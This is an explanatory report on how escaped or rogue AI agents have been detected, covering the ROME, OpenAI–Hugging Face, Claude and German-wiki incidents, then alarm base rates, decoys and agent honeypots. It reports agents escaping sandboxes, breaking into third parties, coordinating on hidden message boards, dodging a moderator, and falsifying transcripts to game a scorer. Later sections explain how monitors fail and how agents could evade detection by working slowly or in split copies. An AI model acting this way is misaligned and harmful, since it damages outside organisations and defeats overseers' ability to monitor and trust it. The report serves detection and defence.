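Alibaba trained the model ROME to carry out programming tasks with tools, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training software rewards success. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical paper on ROME, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. Some were attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptomining.

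The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious connections consistently coincided with episodes in which the model used tools and ran code. The model's logs contained the commands that had opened the connections, and none of the tasks had called for those commands.

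A firewall can identify the server that opened a connection but usually not the program responsible. The training logs showed which program it was. They had recorded the commands from the start, and the alerts gave the team a reason to look for them.

The mining also took GPU capacity away from training, but the paper reports that the first signal came from security monitoring, "not from training curves". A training server is already busy, so mining would stand out less there than in the laptop tests. The firewall could detect the mining because mining programs usually exchange data with outside servers. An agent that used the same GPUs only for inference would not have needed to do so.

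The paper doesn't give the date of the first violation or the number of alerts, so the delay before the team found the cause is unknown. It was longer than a single training run, because the violations recurred across several runs during that time.

### OpenAI's early warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access but could fetch software packages from an internal server. Agents had discovered in May that they could also use this server to leave messages for one another. OpenAI describes four occasions when its staff or monitoring tools noticed something.

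| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know how significant the board was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
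| 5 July | The package server had failed under heavy use by the agents | Responders found that agents had taken over the server, then rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual requests connected with access permissions | OpenAI stopped the tests and investigated |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Responders identified where the scan came from and found the message board, but they misjudged how serious it was, perhaps because hacking is expected in a test of hacking ability. In the failure on 5 July, as in the discovery of the Morris worm, an overloaded machine drew people's attention.

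Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server on 8 July and soon set up a new message board there. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in just over five days. The next alert in OpenAI's account came six days after the attack had ended.

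### What Hugging Face noticed

According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last action investigators recovered was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut off the agents' network access. Hugging Face therefore took less than two and a half days to discover and stop the intrusion, well under Mandiant's 14-day median for discovery alone.

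Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a detection system flagged the intrusion by connecting several alerts, none of which revealed it alone. The system uses a language model to separate real signals from routine alerts.

Hugging Face could have noticed the intrusion sooner. According to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, the company's defences blocked numerous attempts over several days, but nobody acted on the records. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that several monitoring tools produced alerts during the attack, but the company did not prioritise or combine these alerts in time. Hugging Face has since ensured that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

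The delay mattered because the agents worked quickly. They carried out 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions on 11 July, more than five a minute, and about 94% of the total by the end of 12 July.

The captured servers also sent regular messages, but to other agents rather than a human operator. OpenAI reports that a script on these servers fetched a file of commands every five seconds, which would be 17,280 requests a day from each server. The requests were as regular as beacons, but their destination would not have looked unusual, because the file was in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform and the servers existed to process datasets.

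Investigators got their most detailed record from the agents' own logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it retrieved these logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. The company then matched them with its own logs. The agents had encoded much of their data, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the data.

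Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about some Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating the 19 July alert. OpenAI discovered its own role when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked those credentials because of the attack, as Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

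OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in, partly by luck. The 19 July alert came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, separately from the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, the connection might have depended on Hugging Face recognising the name of OpenAI's package server in its own evidence.

### Could OpenAI have relied on the transcripts?

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI expanded the system after the incident and by then knew what the system needed to catch. The company gives no false-alarm rate.

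The transcripts were also not completely reliable. In about 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified small parts to make it appear that they had run a different command. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had obtained their answers.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure, unless OpenAI means only that the agents did not alter the logs after the system wrote them, since an unaltered log can still contain a misleading entry.

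Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their data also omitted a small fraction of the relevant activity. They did not examine how OpenAI detected and investigated the incident, so the dates of its alerts and the details of how it handled them come from the company's own account.

### Claude's unnoticed intrusions

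After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic found its incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The search took at most nine days. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for at least three months before anyone looked for it.

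Two of the three organisations told Anthropic that they had not detected the activity (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

Claude's activity could have been noticed. The test runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one incident, Claude downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, it published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic has not named the organisations or said which two missed the activity, so it is unclear whether those two had monitoring that should have caught it.

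Each run involved a single copy of Claude, while about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A lone agent makes fewer attempts and sets off fewer alerts, which may be why these victims saw nothing. Hugging Face may also have had better monitoring. Four victims are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic missed the incident in its first search because it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered it in August, when they came across the transcripts while gathering material for METR.

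The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which would take one person more than 17 years to read at one a minute without a break. Claude read the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents but no others as serious. Those four incidents consisted of seven test runs, or about one in every 1.3 million flagged transcripts.

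Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it announced in July. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true and concluded that nobody was being harmed.

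In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed, since the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the internet was real. The first scan of the 481 million transcripts avoided this problem by looking for signs of real internet access, regardless of what the model had written about them.

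### Messages on a German wiki

The fourth discovery came from outside the companies. Agents used DseWiki as a message board. Fortune (2026) describes the site as a largely dormant German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the agents posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, sharing test answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has since acknowledged the activity.

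Willison's timeline dates the first posts, which were lists of links, to 24 May. A human moderator noticed them on 2 June and removed them as spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". The activity stopped on 22 June but returned briefly at the start of July.

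A person noticed the agents' posts after nine days but apparently did not realise what had produced them. Researchers worked that out only in late August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. By then the posts were about three months old. Many of the agents had identified themselves as OpenAI agents, so concealment does not explain the delay. Thousands of new edits stand out on a dormant wiki, but such a wiki has few readers to notice them.

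OpenAI may have known earlier. Willison presumes the activity stopped on 22 June because the company shut the agents down, but agents also stop when their test runs end. Wijk and colleagues saw many of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack stop at about the same time on 12 July and could not establish why.

Once the wiki was public knowledge, similar sites were easier to find. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the odd names and repeated phrases the wiki agents had used. Within hours of the first report, he was sharing other sites he had found. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that his group has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class.

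Such a search finds only agents that resemble a known case. Its results are also hard to verify, because volunteers can read the posts but can't look up the account or machine behind them. In a later report, Fortune (2026) says the agents on the newly found sites seem to have been built by OpenAI, but Axios notes that most of the sites volunteers found have not been linked to any company. Most of these sites contain only a handful of posts, and many of the finds have not been independently confirmed.

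### Trace, observer and delay

The delays in the table run from the agents' first known activity in each case, or from the break-in where there was one.

| Incident | Trace that led to discovery | Observer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Firewall alerts, then matching training logs | Alibaba's cloud firewall and the training team | Unknown, but longer than one training run |
| Hugging Face, by the victim | Several security alerts in combination | Hugging Face | Less than two and a half days |
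| Hugging Face, by the developer | Unusual permission requests, then matching credentials | OpenAI, with information from Hugging Face | Nine days |
| Claude, three incidents | Transcripts | Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Claude, fourth incident | Transcripts | Anthropic | About seven months |
| German wiki, taken for spam | Public edits | A moderator | Nine days |
| German wiki, recognised as agents | Public edits | Outside researchers | About three months |

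Much of the delay in noticing these agents came after somebody had seen a trace. Alibaba's team first treated its trace as an ordinary security problem, the wiki's moderator deleted traces as spam, and OpenAI's responders let a test continue. More sensitive alarms would not have shortened these delays much. In the Claude incidents, by contrast, nobody is known to have noticed any trace until Anthropic began its search.

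Nobody involved is known to have found an agent through processor counters, electricity use, model files or a large transfer of weights. This is weak evidence about how well those traces work, because the developers expected their own GPUs to be running models and the agents had no need to copy their weights.

### Without a developer's transcripts

The main limit on this evidence is that all the agents used the network and ran under their developers' control. None was a local agent that had copied its own weights to someone else's machine. The developer of such an agent would have no transcript of what it did after the copy. The agent's own software might keep one, but on a machine that the agent controlled or whose owner did not know the agent was there.

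Without the developers' transcripts, Hugging Face would still have seen its alerts, and the wiki's edits would still have been public. Alibaba's firewall would have raised the same alarms, but the team would have had to inspect the servers to find the responsible program. The Claude incidents might never have been discovered, since the two organisations that replied had noticed nothing and Anthropic would have had no transcripts to search.

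Outsiders would also have had more trouble working out whose agent they had found. Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail but had to wait for OpenAI to identify the model. If an escaped agent attacked a company, the agent's developer might not know that the weights had left its systems.

All four cases have the same survivorship bias as the malware cases, because they are known only because somebody found them. Each agent also affected something beyond the machine where its model ran, whether another company's servers, a public website or an outside address. A firewall, a victim or a wiki moderator would have nothing to detect if an agent ran its model and did all its work on one machine.

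## Decoys, false alarms and combined signals

Even when an agent leaves a real trace, almost all alarms for that trace can be false. Suppose 10 machines out of a million are running rogue agents, and a detector for sustained GPU load catches 99% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It will flag about 10 machines with rogue agents and about 1,000 without them. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, even though 0.1% is lower than most false-alarm rates researchers have measured for GPU and power detectors.

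The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = R × D ÷ (R × D + N × F)

R is the number of machines with a rogue agent, N is the number without one, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. When N is 100,000 times R, false alarms outnumber real detections even if F is tiny.

People often judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare its target is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) examined its consequences for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and a longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000. Axelsson imagined a network of a few dozen computers that produces a million log records a day. In this example, two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion.

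On that network, a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The detection rate matters much less. If the detector caught 70% of intrusions instead of all of them, the share of real alarms at the lower false-alarm rate would fall only from 66% to 58%.

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, and turned to research on power stations, mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms are false.

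A false-alarm rate must also specify a time period. If the 0.1% applies to each day, the GPU tripwire could produce 30,000 false alarms in a month while the number of rogue agents stayed at ten. The problem is smaller if the same machines trigger the false alarms every day, because an administrator can check each machine once and add it to a list of exceptions.

### Too many alarms to check

Security teams already get more alarms than they can review. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite one study in which security centres received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% of them unreviewed, and another in which up to 99% of alerts were false in some workplaces. In the GPU example, the tripwire flagged nearly all of the ten agents, but a team that checked a random third of the alarms would find about three of them.

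AI tools can speed up the checking. In a controlled test that Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe, analysts with AI assistance finished investigations 45% to 61% faster. In some settings, experimental agents have roughly halved the number of alerts that people had to review, but halving 1,000 false alarms still leaves 500. A tool meant to reduce alerts may also discard real ones.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal. Waiting is reasonable when an intruder does damage slowly, but it is riskier with an agent like the one in Palisade's experiment, which took less than an hour on average to copy itself to the next server.

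Checking fewer machines can help more than any of this. If defenders had good reason to think all ten agents were running within a particular group of 10,000 machines, such as GPU servers with no scheduled work, and checked only those, the same tripwire would give about 10 real alarms and 10 false ones. The defenders would miss any agent running outside that group.

### Combining two signals

Defenders can also require two signals before they investigate. Suppose a tripwire for unexplained model files catches 90% of rogue agents, again with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. About 9 of the 10 agents will set off both tripwires. If the false alarms are independent, 0.1% of the 1,000 machines with a false GPU alarm will also have a false file alarm, which leaves one machine to investigate needlessly.

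But people who lawfully run models on their own machines have both a busy GPU and a large model file. If half of the GPU tripwire's false alarms come from these people, about 500 false alarms remain. In the table, "overlap" is the share of the GPU tripwire's false alarms that also set off the file tripwire.

| Rule for investigating | Agents found, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
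|---|---|---|---|
| GPU alarm alone | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Both alarms, independent | 8.9 | 1 | 90% |
| Both alarms, 1% overlap | 8.9 | 10 | 47% |
| Both alarms, 10% overlap | 8.9 | 100 | 8% |
| Both alarms, 50% overlap | 8.9 | 500 | 2% |
| Either alarm, independent | 10.0 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

An overlap of 1% is enough to make half of the alarms false. Testing each tripwire separately would not reveal this, because the file tripwire can have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% in every row. Defenders have to run both tripwires on the same innocent machines and count how many set off both. The studies of GPU counters, power draw and model files did not measure this overlap.

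Axelsson asked how we can be sure that combined security measures protect a system at least as well as each measure alone. Here, that depends on the rule for combining the two alarms. Responding only when both go off misses one agent in ten, while responding when either goes off catches almost all agents but doubles the false alarms.

### Which signals overlap

Many traces of a local agent have the same innocent explanation, which is that a person is running a model. GPU activity, GPU memory use, electricity use and heat all rise when a model runs, whoever started it.

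| Signals | Innocent cause of both | Likely overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPU load and electricity use | Any heavy computing job | Very high |
| GPU load and a large model file | Lawful use of a local model | High where people work with AI |
| Large download and a new model file | Someone installing a model | High |
| Requests to a model provider and activity at night | A lawful agent working overnight | High |
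| GPU load and attempts to reach unused addresses | An authorised security-testing agent | Probably low |
| Model file and use of a decoy credential | A lawful local agent that finds the credential | Probably low, but unmeasured |

Lawful use of local models is common, and so are altered models. A file that matches no developer's official release is therefore weak evidence of a rogue agent. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,608 collections of models on Hugging Face that people had modified to weaken their safety training. Users had downloaded these models 43.1 million times, though some people may have downloaded more than one.

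Heavy GPU use combined with attempts to reach unused network addresses is a more promising signal. A researcher running a chatbot has no reason to contact unused addresses, and the inventory software that contacts them doesn't need a GPU. However, this combination finds only agents that run a model and search the network from the same machine.

Signals that overlap heavily can still be used to check each other. If a meter on the power cable shows a GPU drawing 400 watts while the operating system reports that it is idle, one of the readings is wrong. The cause could be a faulty sensor or an agent that falsified the software's readings.

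### Decoys

A decoy is a fake credential, file or server that no legitimate user has any reason to touch. Security specialists call a decoy server a honeypot and a decoy credential or file a honeytoken. Mittelsteadt and colleagues trace the use of decoys to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker who had broken into the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

Innocent people almost never touch a decoy, so decoys can have a far lower false-alarm rate than tripwires for ordinary activity, which can make up for a poor detection rate. If decoys caught only three of the ten rogue agents, and one innocent machine in a million touched a decoy, there would be three real alarms for each false one. The GPU tripwire finds more agents, but investigators may never get to them.

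Decoys work well against people. Ferguson-Walter (2022) summarises experiments in which decoys slowed down experienced red-teamers (specialists who attack a network to test it) and set off alerts that revealed the red-teamers' presence. In the largest study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues found, all 120 red-teamers interacted with decoys, including those who knew the network contained some.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants to test decoys on a national scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that it plans to deploy at least 5,000 on the UK internet, 20,000 inside private networks, 200,000 in cloud systems and two million honeytokens. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports positive results from the centre's trials but also a warning that decoys could create a false sense of security. This would happen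 if an organisation assumed it had no intruder because a decoy had raised no alerts.

A decoy catches only an agent that comes across it. An agent that does all its work on one machine will never log in to a decoy server elsewhere, and an agent that explores may find what it needs before it reaches a decoy.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys on a mock database service. A debugging page on the service leaked the real access key, and Ghifiardi placed decoys nearby, including a backup file with a fake key. In both sessions with decoys, an agent using a 9.7-billion-parameter model read the real key and exported the protected records in six requests, without touching a decoy.

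Ghifiardi then moved the bait to the debugging page itself and ran 60 sessions with a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent took the records | Sessions in which it set off the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | No decoy present |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | No decoy present |
| Shows a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Fixing the leak prevented the theft with or without a decoy. The fake key added an alarm, which the system used to cut off the agent. Ghifiardi's instructions told the agent where the page was, so the result of 19 out of 20 does not show how often an agent would find a decoy unaided. Both models were also small.

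An alarm from a decoy can lead to a response in under a second. In another test, on a cloud server, the system refused an intruder's next request within 303 milliseconds of the intruder starting to log in to a decoy, while a legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single trial, but the response was much faster than a router's report of a large transfer, which can take minutes.

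The low false-alarm rate may not last as organisations use more AI agents. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had a valid key in its instructions but fetched the debugging page, chose the fake key and lost its access. In another test, a legitimate agent with a different model saw the fake key and did not use it. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but if one legitimate agent in 1,000 made this mistake, decoys would have the same false-alarm rate per agent as the GPU tripwire has per machine. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding in ways that are easy to reverse, such as a 15-minute block.

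### Honeypots built for AI agents

An ordinary honeypot records attackers of every kind, most of them simple automatic programs. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one that Palisade Research built to pick out AI agents. It imitated a poorly secured server and displayed text containing instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack program would ignore. The researchers then used reply times to rule out people, since the AI agents they tested typically answered within 1.7 seconds. Most ordinary attack programs were just as fast, so reply time alone could not identify the agents.

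In about three months, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 attempts to interact with it and 8 possible AI agents, or about one per million attempts. By December 2025, its dashboard listed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 possible agents, three of which had passed both tests. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report the same counts of agents for early 2026, after more than 21 million attempts.

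The true number of agents could be lower or higher than 14. The dashboard counts attempts, and the 14 attempts came from only seven network addresses, so the same agent may appear several times. But the honeypot could not identify an agent that ignored the planted instructions, and developers increasingly train models to ignore such instructions. Reworr and Volkov also note that they observed only a small part of the internet and that attackers with more valuable targets may never have visited their server. All of these counts predate the incidents of summer 2026, so they are weak evidence of how common such agents are now.

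Newer honeypots are designed to identify the model behind an attack. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes fake services that withhold something an agent wants, such as credentials, until it has written a piece of text. The researchers compared this text with samples from known models, and also used the model's name when an agent gave it. They picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, where guessing would score about 7%. In a separate experiment, they identified which of four harnesses (the software around the model) an agent was using in 92% of runs. The wording still held useful clues when they told agents to give a false name.

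A method like this might have helped Hugging Face work out whose model attacked it in July. The 90% figure applies only to models the researchers had samples from, and a model that had changed its own weights might not match any of them. Identifying the model also would not show whether anyone authorised the agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that distinguishing highly autonomous agents under human control from those outside it is an unsolved problem. Agents can also learn to recognise some honeypots, so a design that works now may catch fewer agents later.

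### The May 2026 proposal

In their May 2026 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose much wider use of honeypots designed for AI agents. A rogue agent would need computing power, money or access to other machines to keep running, so they suggest placing decoys around GPU clusters, stores of cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. They describe this use as speculative but think it could provide one of the few early warnings of such an agent.

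Another proposal is for AI companies to keep decoy files that look like model weights and raise an alarm when anyone reads, edits or moves one. This could reveal an attempt at self-exfiltration before any weights left the company. Backup programs and virus scanners read files too, so a company would have to exclude them or accept regular false alarms.

Decoys could help with agents that a company deploys itself, because each has a defined job. An agent that opens a decoy outside its job has exceeded its limits, whether it acted on its own or an attacker had taken it over. Ghifiardi's legitimate agent is hard to judge by this rule, because it was doing its assigned task but with the wrong key.

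Under the proposal, governments and philanthropists would pay for research on agent honeypots and encourage companies to sell them. Organisations that already run honeypots would start recording which visitors are AI agents. Costs range from a few thousand dollars for a simple system to tens of millions for a very large one. Mittelsteadt and colleagues present decoys as one layer of detection among several, because they catch only the attackers who happen to touch them.

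### Doing less to be seen less

Most traces weaken when an agent does less, but the agent also gets less done. At its usual 16,700 steps a day, the example agent would need six days for a job of 100,000 steps. At a tenth of that rate, it would need 60 days. Its electricity use and GPU activity would fall, and if it were a hybrid agent, its requests and spending would too, but its weights would still take up 54 gigabytes.

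Working slowly therefore gives defenders more time to find the files. If a weekly disk search has a 50% chance of finding the weights, an agent that finishes after one search would escape detection half the time, while one that stays for eight searches would escape about 0.4% of the time. This assumes that the searches are independent, but a search that skips a folder one week will probably skip it the next week too.

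Some traces depend on the number of actions, not their speed. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested made about 52 attempts to break into machines in a typical week. If each attempt had a 2% chance of setting off an alarm that someone acted on, the chance of at least one such alarm would be 65%, whether the attempts took a week or a year. With a 5% chance per attempt, it would be 93%.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue similarly for several layers of defence. Each layer forces an intruder to make more attempts, and each attempt is another chance to notice the intruder. They cite modelling in which modest improvements in detection sharply reduced an attacker's chance of success. They also warn that agents may stay below the thresholds of anomaly detectors. This is a problem for alarms that count events per hour, but not for decoys, which a single touch sets off.

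The argument that slowness is a disadvantage fails if the agent has no deadline. One of the experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed pointed out that an agent with unlimited time could divide a large task into ordinary steps. Its timing would then look like a person's even if it was not trying to deceive anyone. A very slow agent could also outlast the logs that recorded its arrival.

An agent can do some harm with very little activity. For example, it can delete a database with one command, and the data may be gone before a disk search finds the agent's weights.

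Stored weights are also no help in finding a hybrid agent or one that uses a model the machine's owner installed.

Ten copies of an agent, each running at a tenth of the speed, could match the total output of one fast agent while each machine showed only a tenth of the activity. But they would need ten sets of weights, or 540 gigabytes in all, and copying them would produce network traffic unless the machines already had the model. If the copies shared one machine's model, that machine would have to do all the inference.

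### The dispute over anomaly detection

There are two main ways to decide what should set off an alarm. Signature detection looks for patterns already linked to a threat. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a machine, program or user and flags anything different.

An AI security engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said of anomaly detection that "we never really succeeded at that", and had found signatures more effective. Another interviewee, an AI safety researcher, considered anomaly detection the best available approach to threats nobody has seen before. Rogue agents largely fit that description. The researcher also accepted that a sufficiently advanced AI system could blend in with normal activity.

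Axelsson's review of early detectors partly supports the engineer. The anomaly detectors in a 1993 study by Helman and Liepins had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for Axelsson's small network. The best signature detector in a large test for the US defence research agency DARPA came close to the required standard. But the detectors in that test were far less likely to catch unfamiliar attacks, which are the ones the safety researcher wanted anomaly detection to catch.

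The same review reports a more encouraging result from 1999, when Warrender and colleagues recorded the requests that nine Unix programs made to the operating system, mostly on machines in everyday use. They trained several detectors to recognise each program's normal sequences of requests. Two came close to Axelsson's target of catching 70% of intrusions with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

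A system program does the same few things over and over, so a detector can learn nearly all of its normal behaviour. The power monitors that caught malware and hidden training also had only a few fixed tasks to learn. Clark and colleagues expected their monitor to raise false alarms on an ordinary PC.

The engineer's experience and these results are therefore compatible. People constantly visit new websites and install new software, and a detector trained on their old routine flags each change as an anomaly. Frequent retraining would reduce these false alarms, but Axelsson warns that an attacker could gradually train such a system to classify hostile activity as normal.

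Machines with a stable routine, such as payroll servers, often have no GPU to run a large model, while the workload of a research group's GPU servers may change every day. Anomaly detection is therefore most likely to find a local agent on GPUs that do one fixed job or should be idle.
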